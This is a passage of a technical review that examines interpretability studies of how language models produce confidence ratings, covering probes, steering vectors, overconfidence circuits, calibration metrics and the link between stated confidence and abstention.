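In the abstention task, the colon is the last token before the choice, so its state determines whether Gemma abstains. In the rating task, the answer is already fixed, and the model can assess it at later tokens by attending to it directly. The confidence colon is the proper counterpart to the abstention colon because both come just before the measured output. Steering also worked best at similar layers, layer 31 for abstention and layers 30 to 35 for ratings at the confidence colon.

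The multiple-choice format also lets a model assess the answers before picking one. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Gemma's internal state before it chose an answer explained 39% of the variation in the confidence ratings it gave in a separate run, about twice the figure for the trivia questions.

So the results don't contradict each other, but they leave open whether abstention and ratings share a source. Researchers could test this by steering Gemma before it chooses an option, keeping the choice fixed, and then having it rate its confidence in that choice. If the rating changed, part of it would come from an assessment Gemma made before answering.

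### Shared circuits for answers and uncertainty

In an earlier study, *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) concluded that models produce uncertainty in largely the same parts of the network that produce their answers. This seems to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' account of a separate evaluation after the answer.

Teplica and colleagues trained a probe to estimate the chance that a model would answer a question correctly. They trained it on the last layer's hidden state at the end of the question, before the model began to answer, and used the share of 32 sampled answers that were correct as the target. The study covered eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters.

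In one experiment, researchers set the output of a single attention or feed-forward step to zero and compared the loss of accuracy with the change in the probe's estimate. In 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, the two matched better than when the layers were shuffled. The median R² was 0.33, a moderate match.

In another, they blanked out the name in a question, such as "Google Street View", and restored one hidden state at a time. They predicted that each restoration would bring back the same fraction of the model's probability for the right answer (m) as of the probe's estimate (p):

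(m restored − m corrupted) / (m clean − m corrupted) = (p restored − p corrupted) / (p clean − p corrupted)

If restoring a state brought the probe's output halfway back, the probability of the right answer should also return halfway. This rule explained more than 60% of the variation in most cases.

Some of this agreement is expected, because a probe that predicts whether a model can recall a fact should respond when researchers interfere with the recall. Setting a step's output to zero can also damage the model's language in general, as Teplica and colleagues point out, and this damage could affect both accuracy and the probe.

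More importantly, they never asked a model to rate its confidence. Their probe estimates the chance of success from the question alone, while a rating concerns a particular answer. Teplica and colleagues also removed steps for all tokens at once, whereas Kumaran and colleagues changed single tokens. A layer could help recall the answer at one token and assess it at another, so both sets of findings can be true.

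The error-detection study compared the two kinds of signal directly, using one probe for Gemma's verdict and another for its success over 20 sampled answers. In the newline's hidden state, the two probes' weights were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of only 0.007. This doesn't guarantee that the signals are independent, although Kumaran and colleagues took it as confirmation that they are. If two numbers in a hidden state always rise and fall together, a probe that uses one and a probe that uses the other have perpendicular weights but identical scores.

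Their regression is better evidence. It already included success over the 20 samples, stated confidence, the verdict and answer probability, and adding the newline probe raised its AUROC for predicting a changed answer from 0.919 to 0.958. The newline therefore contains information about the particular answer that the chance of success on the question doesn't capture.

Establishing a real conflict would require both measurements in one experiment. Researchers could repeat Teplica and colleagues' ablations while a model rates a fixed answer, and record the model's accuracy, the probe's estimate and the rating. If ratings come from a separate evaluation, some ablations should disrupt them while leaving the model's recall of the answer intact. If none does, the evaluation after the answer probably depends on the same components that produce the answer.

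## Two explanations of inflated stated confidence

Two groups of researchers have looked inside small open models to find out why a model can assess its answer and still rate it too highly. Miao and Ungar, in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, propose that the hidden states contain a good estimate of accuracy, but the model doesn't use it when it states a number. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, propose that a small set of components raises the rating whether or not the answer is right.

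An invented example shows how the two explanations would differ. Suppose a model has an accurate internal estimate p of its chance of being right, and a push adds 2 to the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), of its stated confidence. If the estimate isn't connected to the stated confidence, the model starts from 50% on every question.

| Internal estimate | Connected, with push | Unconnected, with push | Connected, push removed | Unconnected, push removed |
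|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | 88% | 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 88% | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 97% | 88% | 80% | 50% |

If the only problem is an upward push on stated confidence, the ratings are too high but still in the right order, so removing the push corrects them. If the ratings are not connected to the model's internal uncertainty, removing the push just leaves the model giving every answer the same, lower rating. A real model could have both a weak connection and a strong push.

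### Separate probes for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, mostly as base models. They sampled 50 answers to each question and measured the model's accuracy on it as the share that were correct. They trained a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights, to predict this accuracy from the hidden state at the end of a prompt that asked only for a solution.

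In Qwen, the layer-21 probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80. On new questions, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy. Another probe, trained on prompts that asked only for a confidence rating, explained up to 85% of the variation in ratings.

The two probes' weights were almost perpendicular at every layer, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its accuracy and its stated confidence separately, and that the information about accuracy is present but "the generation process simply fails to use it".

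### How perpendicular probes can agree

As with the two probes on Gemma's newline, perpendicular weights don't guarantee independent readings, because the readings also depend on how the hidden states vary. For weights u and v, and hidden states with covariance matrix Σ, the correlation between the readings is

corr(u · h, v · h) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

The cosine is the same formula with Σ left out:

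cos(u, v) = uᵀv / √(uᵀu × vᵀv)

The two are guaranteed to match only if the hidden states vary equally in every direction, with no correlation between their numbers.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The first number gives the model's accuracy and the second gives its stated confidence. The accuracy probe has weights (1, 0) and the confidence probe has weights (0, 1), so their cosine is zero. But uᵀΣv is 0.8 and both terms under the square root are 1, so the two probes' readings have a correlation of 0.8.

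In the same example, however, the mean differences are nearly parallel. Questions with high accuracy also tend to have high stated confidence, so the mean difference for accuracy points along (1, 0.8) and the one for confidence points along (0.8, 1). The cosine between them is 1.6 / 1.64, or about 0.98.

The choice of formula also matters in real models. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on different kinds of true and false statements in Llama 3.3 70B and tested each probe on the other kinds. The formula with Σ predicted how well the probes transferred (R² = 0.98) better than the plain cosine did (R² = 0.56). Probe weights can also point in a very different direction from the mean difference for the same property. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the median cosine between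 probe weights and a vector almost identical to the mean difference was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen2.5 7B.

Miao and Ungar's results contain the same contrast. When they used mean differences instead of probe weights, the cosine between the accuracy and confidence directions reached +0.26 at layer 21. This doesn't imply a strong link, since a cosine of 0.26 would correspond to a correlation of only 0.13 in the two-number example. But it shows that the near-zero cosine between the probes depends on how the directions are computed.

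They anticipated the objection and ran further tests. In one, they took five directions for each property and looked for the combinations whose readings correlated most strongly on test questions. The strongest correlation was between 0.23 and 0.36 at most layers, and the highest was 0.40. This test takes the variation in the hidden states into account, so it is much better evidence for a weak link than the perpendicular weights are. But the accuracy directions in these further tests explained at most about 30% of the variation in accuracy, so they may have missed part of the signal.

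A weak correlation between the two probes' readings is also hard to interpret. One probe predicts accuracy and the other predicts ratings, so if the ratings don't track accuracy, the readings of two good probes won't correlate strongly either, whatever the reason for the mismatch. The geometry therefore mostly reflects that mismatch, and we can't use it to determine whether the accuracy signal affects the rating.

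### Steering the stated number

To show that a direction controls the rating, Miao and Ungar built a steering vector from eleven versions of the confidence prompt, ten of which included an added note. In one note they told the model to assume it was probably wrong and to give most problems a rating below 20, and in another they called it a capable problem solver. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state for ratings below 25% from the average for ratings above 75%. They averaged these differences over questions and added the result to the hidden state while the model wrote its rating.

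| Average stated confidence (%) | Push of −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.25 | No push | +0.25 | +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, maths | 18.2 | 29.3 | 37.4 | 45.3 | 55.1 | 85.8 |
| Mistral base, maths | 23.1 | 51.4 | 57.2 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 99.0 |
| Qwen base, maths | 29.3 | 35.7 | 48.6 | 66.0 | 82.1 | 92.5 |
| Llama chat | 11.4 | 39.2 | 85.8 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 95.8 |
| Mistral chat | 37.6 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 63.2 | 80.5 | 90.2 |
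| Qwen chat | 38.6 | 75.5 | 86.5 | 88.4 | 90.3 | 98.6 |

The strengths are multiples of the hidden state's average length, so even the weakest pushes were larger than those Kumaran and colleagues used on confidence ratings.

A vector built from maths problems also changed ratings on trivia and exam questions, although much less in Qwen than in the other two models. With the vector at zero strength, Llama's average rating on TriviaQA is 48.1% in one table and 24.2% in another. The vector has no effect at that strength, so it can't account for the difference, which is unexplained.

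The vector controls the stated confidence, but the notes specified how confident the model should be. The vector may therefore represent following such a note, or just a preference for writing high numbers. The researchers didn't check whether it also changes hedging or abstention.

The method also removes most of the accuracy signal. It compares versions of the same question, so anything that makes one question harder than another cancels out. Miao and Ungar designed it this way to keep difficulty out of the vector. But a model's accuracy also varies from question to question, so the steering results can't show whether differences in accuracy normally affect the rating.

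Testing that would mean adding or deleting the accuracy direction while the model rates its confidence. Miao and Ungar steered only the confidence vector. The mean difference for accuracy would be a better steering direction than the probe's weights, since a good probe's weights can steer poorly.

### Steering with a signal of success

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) came closer to the missing test in *The Value Axis*. They built a direction from 300 conversations in which an assistant tries to guess a hidden writing rule, such as "include a dash", and gets +1 or −1 for each attempt. They took a paragraph that follows the rule, from after the assistant has discovered it, and subtracted the average hidden state before the point where the paragraph meets the rule from the average after that point. The assistant is never asked to rate its confidence in these conversations.

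They then gave Qwen3-8B about 400 partly written solutions to competition maths problems and asked whether the answer would be correct. Steering towards success made the model reply "yes" more often. When they asked whether the answer would be *incorrect*, the same steering made it reply "yes" less often, so the direction doesn't simply promote the word "yes".

This is evidence that a signal of success can affect a model's stated judgment. It is weaker evidence that the signal estimates accuracy, since the direction could represent a more general optimism. Jiang and colleagues also trained 50 copies of the model, each to choose a particular word from a list. After training, the preferred word had the highest value along the direction 36.2% of the time, up from 21%, although the word had nothing to do with solving a problem. When the researchers told models to use their preferred words as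 names in code, the models wrote fewer explanatory comments, as they did when steered towards success. Training can therefore raise this signal for reasons unrelated to accuracy, which would have much the same effect as pushing it upward.

Other internal signals have little effect on confidence ratings. Cheng and colleagues steered three reasoning models along a direction linked to settling on a proposed answer. This moved the models' ratings by less than one point on average, on a scale from 0 to 9. Steering along the direction built from confidence ratings usually moved them by more than two points, except where they were already near the top.

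### From base models to chat models

The last three rows of the steering table give results for chat models steered with vectors from the base models. The steering works, which shows that chat training left the confidence direction at least partly in place. Miao and Ungar suggest that chat models are overconfident because they fail to read out a signal they still have.

The base model's vector would also still work if chat training had mainly pushed the hidden states further up the direction. The Llama and Qwen figures fit this explanation quite well. Without steering, both chat models gave average ratings of about 88%, far higher than their base versions did. The weakest downward steering hardly changed these ratings, but stronger steering lowered them sharply, as would happen if the hidden states were well into the range that produces top ratings. Mistral's chat model gave much lower ratings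 and responded more gradually.

### Rating a problem before solving it

The sign of the link between accuracy and confidence seemed to depend on the prompt. When Miao and Ungar asked only for a rating, the mean differences for accuracy and confidence had a cosine of up to +0.26. When they asked for a solution as well, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. They call this the "Reasoning Contamination Effect" and suggest that the effort of solving a hard problem wrongly raises the model's confidence.

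The two figures come from different layers, 21 and 15, but that doesn't explain the change of sign, because the cosine for the combined prompt was negative at every layer. The proposed explanation has a problem with timing, however. The combined prompt tells the model to rate its confidence before solving the problem, and the researchers say they used hidden states from the end of the prompt throughout. The model had not yet written any reasoning, so written reasoning can't have affected those states. The instruction to solve the problem or the different prompt format might have. Moving the rating request to the end of the solution would show the effect of the reasoning itself.

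They also report that steering confidence under the combined prompt reduced accuracy. Adding a vector this large might impair problem-solving regardless of its direction. Steering with a random vector of the same length would have tested that.

### Using the probe to set the rating

Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to correct the ratings. They rescaled the probe's estimate of the model's accuracy on each question, using labelled examples, and chose the steering strength whose average confidence rating matched the result. In Llama, a steering strength of −0.50 gave an average rating of 29.3% on maths problems, so they would use about that strength for a problem with an estimated accuracy of 29%.

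On maths problems, this cut the calibration error from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. The error fell by a factor of 3.4 to 10.6, a wider range than the factor of 4 to 7 given in the paper.

The researchers' program connects the probe to the rating, as in Ji and colleagues' repair of hedging. The paper doesn't report how well the probe's own estimate would score. If it scored as well as the steered rating, steering only made the model state the estimate and didn't make it more accurate.

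The scores are also easier to achieve than they look. The researchers averaged 50 ratings for each question, while a user would normally see one. They compared this average with the model's accuracy over 50 answers, rather than with whether a single answer was right. If the model gets a question right half the time, a rating of 50% has a Brier score of zero under this method and 0.25 under the usual one. The steered models' scores of 0.021 to 0.035 are therefore not comparable with most other Brier scores.

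### Replacing a wrong answer with the right one

Zhao and colleagues had the chat versions of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B answer a question and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. In one example, the model was asked for Henry Feilden's occupation and answered "architect". The researchers replaced this with the true answer, "politician", and asked for the rating again.

They needed a measure that varies smoothly, so they compared the scores the output layer gives to two sets of numbers:

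D = average score for 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99 − average score for 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30

Each score is for the first token of the number. If D is 10, a typical high number is about 22,000 times as likely as a typical low one. Changes in D correlated with changes in the stated rating at 0.82 in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama.

To find the components behind high ratings, they used only wrong answers for which putting in the truth sharply *lowered* D. In these cases the model was more confident in its own mistake than in the right answer. That looks like a failure to recognise the truth, but further substitutions in Qwen suggest something broader:

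| Replacement for the model's wrong answer | Example | Average change in D |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Another wording of the true answer | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase | board game | −8.68 |

Any replacement lowered confidence by about the same amount. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components respond to whether the model gave the answer, and are largely insensitive to whether the answer is right.

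That conclusion applies to the cases the researchers selected. For some other wrong answers, putting in the truth *raised* confidence. The researchers left these out of the main analysis and studied them separately, and none of the ten most important components matched those from the main analysis. The models therefore sometimes do respond to the truth, through other components.

### The circuit behind high ratings

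Zhao and colleagues treated each model as a network of attention heads and feed-forward steps joined by more than half a million connections. They estimated each connection's importance from how much its signal changed when they replaced the answer and how strongly D responded to that signal. Keeping only the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, reproduced most of the difference in D between the original and replaced answers.

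Removing the same connections eliminated 74% to 79% of D, depending on the model and question set. In Qwen on PopQA, D fell from 10.05 to 2.13. This drop is about the same as the effect of replacing the answer, so the circuit seems to carry most of that effect. With D at 2.13, the model still favoured high numbers.

Mostly the same components ranked highly across question sets. Eight of Qwen's top ten on PopQA were also in the top ten on both other sets, and a larger Qwen model had a similar circuit. This suggests a general mechanism for ratings rather than a topic-specific one.

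It is less clear that overconfidence originates in the circuit. In Qwen, most of the top components are feed-forward steps in the last third of the network, and the component tests changed them at the last token before the rating. Anything that affects the rating has to pass through late layers at that token. If the model had computed an inflated assessment earlier, for instance at the newline that Kumaran and colleagues studied in Gemma, these components could only be turning it into a number.

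Zhao and colleagues also compared the circuit with the one that produces the answer and found little overlap. They take this to suggest that stated confidence is poorly connected to the computation of facts. But recalling an answer and writing a rating are different tasks, so even a rating faithfully based on a stored assessment could rely on different late components from those that produce the answer.

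### An excellent calibration error from a constant

Changing just ten components improved calibration dramatically. Zhao and colleagues tried two methods: replacing each component's output at the last token with a fixed average, and steering, which subtracts a multiple of the difference between its average outputs for the original and replaced answers. For Llama on PopQA, the results were:

| | Calibration error | Brier score |
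|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Fixed average | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Steering, strength 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Steering, strength 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 |
| Always stating 20%, if 20% of answers are right | 0 | 0.160 |

The last row is a calculation, not an experiment. The calibration error is zero because the constant rating equals the accuracy, and the Brier score is

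0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.128 + 0.032 = 0.160

So the best calibration error in the table, 0.018, comes with almost the same Brier score as a model that gives every answer the same rating. An accuracy of about 20% is realistic here, since *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) reports 18.5% for this Llama model on PopQA, though with its own prompt and grading. At 18.5% accuracy, a model that always stated 20% would have a calibration error of 0.015 and a Brier score of 0.151, both better than the fixed average.

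This is roughly what the intervention should do. Once those ten components contain nothing specific to the answer, the ratings move towards a constant, and the calibration error is small if that constant happens to be near the model's accuracy. Models are right much more often on MMLU, an exam with four options per question, and there the fixed average barely changed Llama's calibration error (0.171 to 0.166) and slightly worsened its Brier score.

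At a steering strength of 0.5, the ratings kept more information and probably still separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent, although the calibration error was three times as high. The Brier score was 0.146, which is lower than any constant rating could achieve unless accuracy was below about 18%. At strengths of 0.6 and above, the Brier score returned to about 0.16.

A model can have a Brier score near that of a constant and still rate its right answers above its wrong ones. Suppose it rates every right answer at 21% and every wrong one at 20%. If 20% of its answers are right, it has a calibration error of 0.002, a Brier score of 0.157 and a perfect AUROC of 1. The ratings would look constant, but a simple rescaling would make them very useful. The paper reports no AUROC, so we can't tell how well the model's ratings still separate right answers from wrong ones.

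The calibration error is also easy to reduce without changing the network. Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter curve to the stated ratings using labelled answers, reduced it to 0.008 for the same model and questions. Zhao and colleagues include this comparison and say they weren't trying to beat such methods. They argue that the improvement from their intervention is further causal evidence for the circuit. It does show that the circuit affects how high the ratings are, but if giving every answer the same rating would score as well, it can't show that the intervention removed only unjustified confidence.

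### A bonus for the model's own answers

Experiments that change only who appears to have given the answer provide better evidence for an upward push. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six chat models on MMLU. They placed the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's turn, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. Stated percentages were 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared to be the model's own. Confidence expressed in words, converted to a number, was 27 points higher, and the probability the model gave to "True" was 16 points higher.

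The question and answer were the same in both cases, so the estimated chance that the answer was correct should not have changed. The effect on stated percentages ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B. Calibration was better when the answer came from the user, which suggests that models overrate their own answers more than they underrate users' answers.

Chat training seems to make the problem worse. In the same study, the calibration error of the models' answer probabilities was 13 points higher on average after chat training, and the chat format added nearly 3 more. These errors don't measure the own-answer bonus, but base models also had lower calibration errors in nearly every comparison of stated confidence.

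Models favour their own wrong answers even without such a label. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), a model rated its own wrong answer 4.4 points higher than another model's wrong answer to the same question. It rated the right answer only 5.6 points higher than the other model's wrong answer. On questions it got wrong, the model was about as confident in its own answer as in the right one. These results are consistent with confidence that depends weakly on whether an answer is correct and rises when the answer is the model's own. This might happen because the model finds its own answer more plausible, in which case the rise would come from the same beliefs that led to the mistake.

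### What would decide between the explanations

Both explanations can account for ratings that are too high, ratings that respond to steering, and the base model's direction persisting in chat models. Large improvements in calibration error don't distinguish the explanations either, because a fixed reduction and a correction for each question can both produce such improvements.

The two explanations may also apply to different ratings. Miao and Ungar asked models to predict whether they could solve a problem, so a bonus for the model's own answer couldn't have inflated those ratings, because there was no answer yet. Zhao and colleagues asked about an answer the model had already given.

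Stated confidence may also be inflated because the model expresses high confidence by default. In Mazzaccara and colleagues' logic puzzles, Qwen3-4B gave the top confidence rating on 80% of the uncertain puzzles, but used overly firm wording much less often. Suppressing the 20 features most associated with certainty didn't make its wording any less certain on puzzles with a definite answer. The researchers conclude that the model sounds certain by default and that a small set of doubt features has to override this. If so, ratings would stay high whenever the doubt signal is too weak, without a separate component pushing confidence up.

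The easiest way to test for a connection would be to compute the AUROC of D, the score difference that Zhao and colleagues already measure, over all right and wrong answers. Stated ratings can bunch at the top of the scale and hide differences that remain in the scores. If D separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as a probe does, the connection would be largely intact and the main problem would be a push toward high ratings. If D did little better than chance, removing such a push could not repair the ratings. The stated ratings of some other models, including Gemma 3 27B, separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance, so a complete disconnect is unlikely to hold across models.

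Steering along the accuracy direction while the model rates a fixed answer would test whether that signal affects the rating. Another experiment could repeat the own-answer comparison, placing right and wrong answers in either the model's turn or the user's, and then weaken the circuit's ten components. If the circuit unjustifiably raises the model's ratings of its own answers, ratings for the two speakers should move closer together while the gap between right and wrong answers remains. If that gap also shrinks, the components carry information about correctness too, and suppressing them would lower the model's stated confidence without making its ratings more informative.

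## Stated confidence as readiness to stand by an answer

Both explanations of inflated ratings assume that a confidence rating is a flawed estimate of correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Dharshan Kumaran, who also led the newline study, proposes that the rating instead mostly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer.

### Answering first and committing later

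The model answers a question. In a separate run, it is given the question and its answer and rates its confidence. In another run, it is given the question and answer again and chooses between A, which shows the answer to a fictitious user, and B, which replaces the answer with "I don't know". The prompts for answering and rating don't mention this choice, so the model can't adjust its rating to fit the choice.

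Kumaran tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 235B without written reasoning, on factual questions with four options and science questions with ten. For each confidence measure, the study compares how well it predicts the later decision with how well it predicts whether the answer is right:

gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

The AUROC for abstention is the chance that an answer the model withholds has lower confidence than one it commits to. On the factual questions, with ratings in ten classes, the results were:

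| | Stated confidence: correctness | Stated confidence: abstention | Gap | Answer-token confidence: correctness | Answer-token confidence: abstention | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | +0.23 | 0.62 | 0.77 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.80 | +0.26 | 0.66 | 0.62 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.71 | +0.12 | 0.74 | 0.84 | +0.10 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.55 | 0.65 | +0.10 | 0.73 | 0.67 | −0.06 |

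Gemma 4's ratings hardly separate right answers from wrong ones, but they separate fairly well the answers it will commit to from those it will withhold. The gap for stated confidence averaged +0.16 over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. The gap for answer-token confidence averaged only +0.015 over the 16 combinations from these four models.

The contrast is less clear than the averages suggest, because answer-token confidence also has a sizeable gap in Gemma 3 and GPT-4o. The 46 combinations also aren't independent tests, because 30 of them come from the same four models and two question sets, with different prompts and rating formats.

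The standard prompt for the decision, like the one in the earlier abstention study, warned that some questions had no correct option. Removing the warning cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on the factual questions from 72% to 35%, but the gaps for stated confidence remained, so the warning can't be causing them.

The result also held in four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3 235B with reasoning switched on. They answered four sets of questions, the hardest of which was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. The gap was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16. The exception was Kimi K2 on Humanity's Last Exam, where nearly all its ratings were at one end of the scale.

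### How a threshold alone produces a gap

Kumaran considers two accounts of the gap. On the threshold account, a rating is a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model abstains when the estimate is too low. On the commitment account, a rating is the sum of an estimate of correctness and a readiness to commit that is unrelated to correctness, and the model abstains when the sum is too low.

A positive gap fits both accounts. Suppose a model gives 20 answers and abstains whenever its rating is below 0.5:

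| Rating | Right answers | Wrong answers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 2 | commits |
| 0.4 | 4 | 6 | abstains |

These ratings are perfectly calibrated, and there is no separate readiness to commit. The AUROC for abstention is 1, because every withheld answer has a lower rating than every committed one. For correctness, there are 12 × 8 = 96 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher rating in 48 pairs and the same rating in 40. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (48 + 20) / 96, or 0.71. The gap between the two AUROCs is 0.29, larger than any in the table of results.

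The model bases its decision on its own estimate of whether the answer is correct, but correctness also depends on facts the model doesn't have. Even an ideal estimate would therefore predict the decision better than it predicted correctness.

### Removing what answer-token confidence explains

To choose between the accounts, Kumaran uses answer-token confidence as a stand-in for the model's evidence that its answer is right. For each combination of model and question set, a straight line predicts the rating from answer-token confidence, and the test uses what is left over:

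remainder = rating − (a + b × answer-token confidence)

If the line predicts a rating of 0.7 and the model gives 0.9, the remainder is +0.2. According to the paper, if the threshold account is right, the remainder is only noise and should predict neither abstention nor correctness. If the commitment account is right, the remainder should predict abstention but not correctness.

Across the eight combinations of the four non-reasoning models and two question sets, the remainder had a median AUROC of 0.64 for predicting abstention and 0.49 for predicting correctness. The AUROC for abstention ranged from 0.54 for GPT-4o to 0.77 for Gemma 4, both on the factual questions. Subtracting in the other direction, to leave the part of answer-token confidence that ratings don't explain, gave 0.63 for abstention and 0.69 for correctness. The two remainders therefore predict abstention about equally well,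 but only the one from answer-token confidence predicts correctness.

This shows that ratings and decisions share something that answer-token confidence misses. But it doesn't rule out the threshold account, because the paper is wrong about what that account predicts. If the model abstains when a noisy estimate is too low, the noise affects both the decision and the rating.

For example, suppose the evidence gives each of ten answers a 0.6 probability of being right, and six are right. An error unrelated to correctness raises the model's estimate to 0.8 for five answers and lowers it to 0.4 for the other five, with three right answers in each group. The model states these estimates as its confidence ratings and abstains when they are below 0.5. Subtracting the evidence-based 0.6 from each rating leaves +0.2 or −0.2. These remainders predict abstention perfectly but predict correctness no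 better than chance. The paper takes this kind of result as a sign of a separate commitment component.

| What the remainder contains | Predicts abstention? | Predicts correctness? |
|---|---|---|
| Error that enters only when the model states its rating | no | no |
| Error in an estimate that ratings and decisions share | yes | no |
| Separate readiness to commit | yes | no |
| Evidence of correctness missing from answer-token confidence | yes | yes |

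The test is evidence against the first possibility and weaker evidence against the last, but it can't distinguish between the middle two. The model rates an answer and decides whether to show it in separate runs, so a shared error would have to occur consistently in both. That is plausible, because a fluent answer might seem more reliable than it is each time.

The subtraction also causes problems when ratings bunch together. When Gemma 4 rated its answers to the science questions from 0 to 100, it gave 98.6% of them a rating of 100. Subtracting the line takes slightly more from answers with high answer-token confidence, so the remainder mostly ranks answers in the reverse order of their answer-token confidence. Its AUROC for correctness is 0.215, close to the 0.21 that would result from reversing answer-token confidence, which has an AUROC of 0.79.

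Kumaran treats these numerical ratings as unusable. But several of the ten-class remainders also have AUROCs for correctness below 0.5, which the paper cites as evidence against the threshold account. Ratings that are less tightly bunched near the top could produce a milder version of the same effect. This effect would also lower the AUROC for abstention, so the remainder may be more strongly linked to abstention than it appears. It also makes the lack of a link to correctness less certain.

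### Whether answer-token confidence is a good enough stand-in

Answer-token confidence is a reasonable choice in the non-reasoning models because its AUROC for correctness was 0.62 to 0.80, higher than stated confidence's in every combination. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* also reports that, in small chat models, the spread of output probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence does.

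Answer-token confidence is the best available measure, but it may be incomplete. In the error-detection study of Gemma 3, answer probability hardly predicted which of its own mistakes the model would reject, while stated confidence predicted this fairly well. Some evidence about correctness may therefore appear only when a model evaluates a finished answer. If answer-token confidence misses this evidence, it stays in the remainder, and the test could wrongly count part of it as readiness to commit.

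A fairer comparison would use P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, because it is measured after the answer, as ratings and decisions are. If P(True) showed as large a gap as the ratings, the gap would have more to do with evaluating an answer already given than with putting confidence into words.

Answer-token confidence is a much poorer proxy in reasoning models. Such a model has usually settled on an answer before writing it, so the answer token has a probability close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. Kumaran therefore cut off most of the reasoning texts at 95% of their length and asked the model for its current answer. Even then, stated confidence predicted correctness better than answer-token confidence in four of seven combinations. In Qwen3, answer-token confidence had AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.56.

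Subtracting such a weak measure removes little evidence of correctness. After Kumaran also controlled for whether the answer was right, the ratings kept a median of 87% of their power to predict abstention. The ratings therefore do more than separate right answers from wrong ones, but their remaining predictive power may still depend partly on the strength of the evidence.

A better stand-in would use the whole reasoning text. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) measures uncertainty at each token and finds that how it changes over the text strongly predicts whether the final answer to a maths or logic problem is right. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports results consistent with models computing uncertainty throughout their reasoning but revealing it at only a few tokens.

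Stated confidence can also track correctness closely. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found that stated confidence predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 in two model families. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the gap could be at most 0.044 in one and 0.063 in the other. The test had only 100 trivia questions and very few wrong answers, but it suggests a large gap isn't inevitable.

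### The coming decision in the hidden states

Kumaran also looked for the later decision in Gemma 4's hidden states at the token right after the answer, which corresponds to the newline in Gemma 3. The prompt has not yet mentioned abstaining at that token. Over 2,000 factual questions, a probe at layer 38 predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Results for Gemma 3 were similar, at 0.95 and 0.64.

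The hidden state contains more information about the decision than the model's ratings do. Combining both kinds of rating with answer-token confidence predicted Gemma 4's decision with an AUROC of about 0.82, 0.12 below the probe's. At the end of the question, before the options, the decision probe reached only 0.68. Kumaran concludes that the signal emerges largely after the model has committed to an answer, but the model also reads the options between these two positions, which could account for part of the rise.

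The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 doesn't separate the two accounts any better than the original gap did. The model always picked its most probable output, so the question, the answer and the instructions completely determined its decision. Correctness also depends on facts about the world that the model may have no way of knowing. A probe that read only an estimate of correctness would therefore show the same imbalance.

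The weights of the two probes were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.01. As with the earlier pairs of probes, this doesn't make the signals independent. It was also to be expected here, because correctness was almost unrelated to the decision to withhold an answer. Gemma 4 withheld 14.1% of its right answers and 16.9% of its wrong ones.

The decision probe's readings fell into two clusters, and the smaller one contained 15.7% of the questions, close to the abstention rate of 15.3%. Kumaran interprets this as a nearly all-or-nothing signal that exists before the model is asked to decide. But if the probe was trained on the same 2,000 questions, the training could have partly produced the clusters, because a probe with thousands of weights can separate almost any two groups of that size.

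### Steering with the part unique to stated confidence

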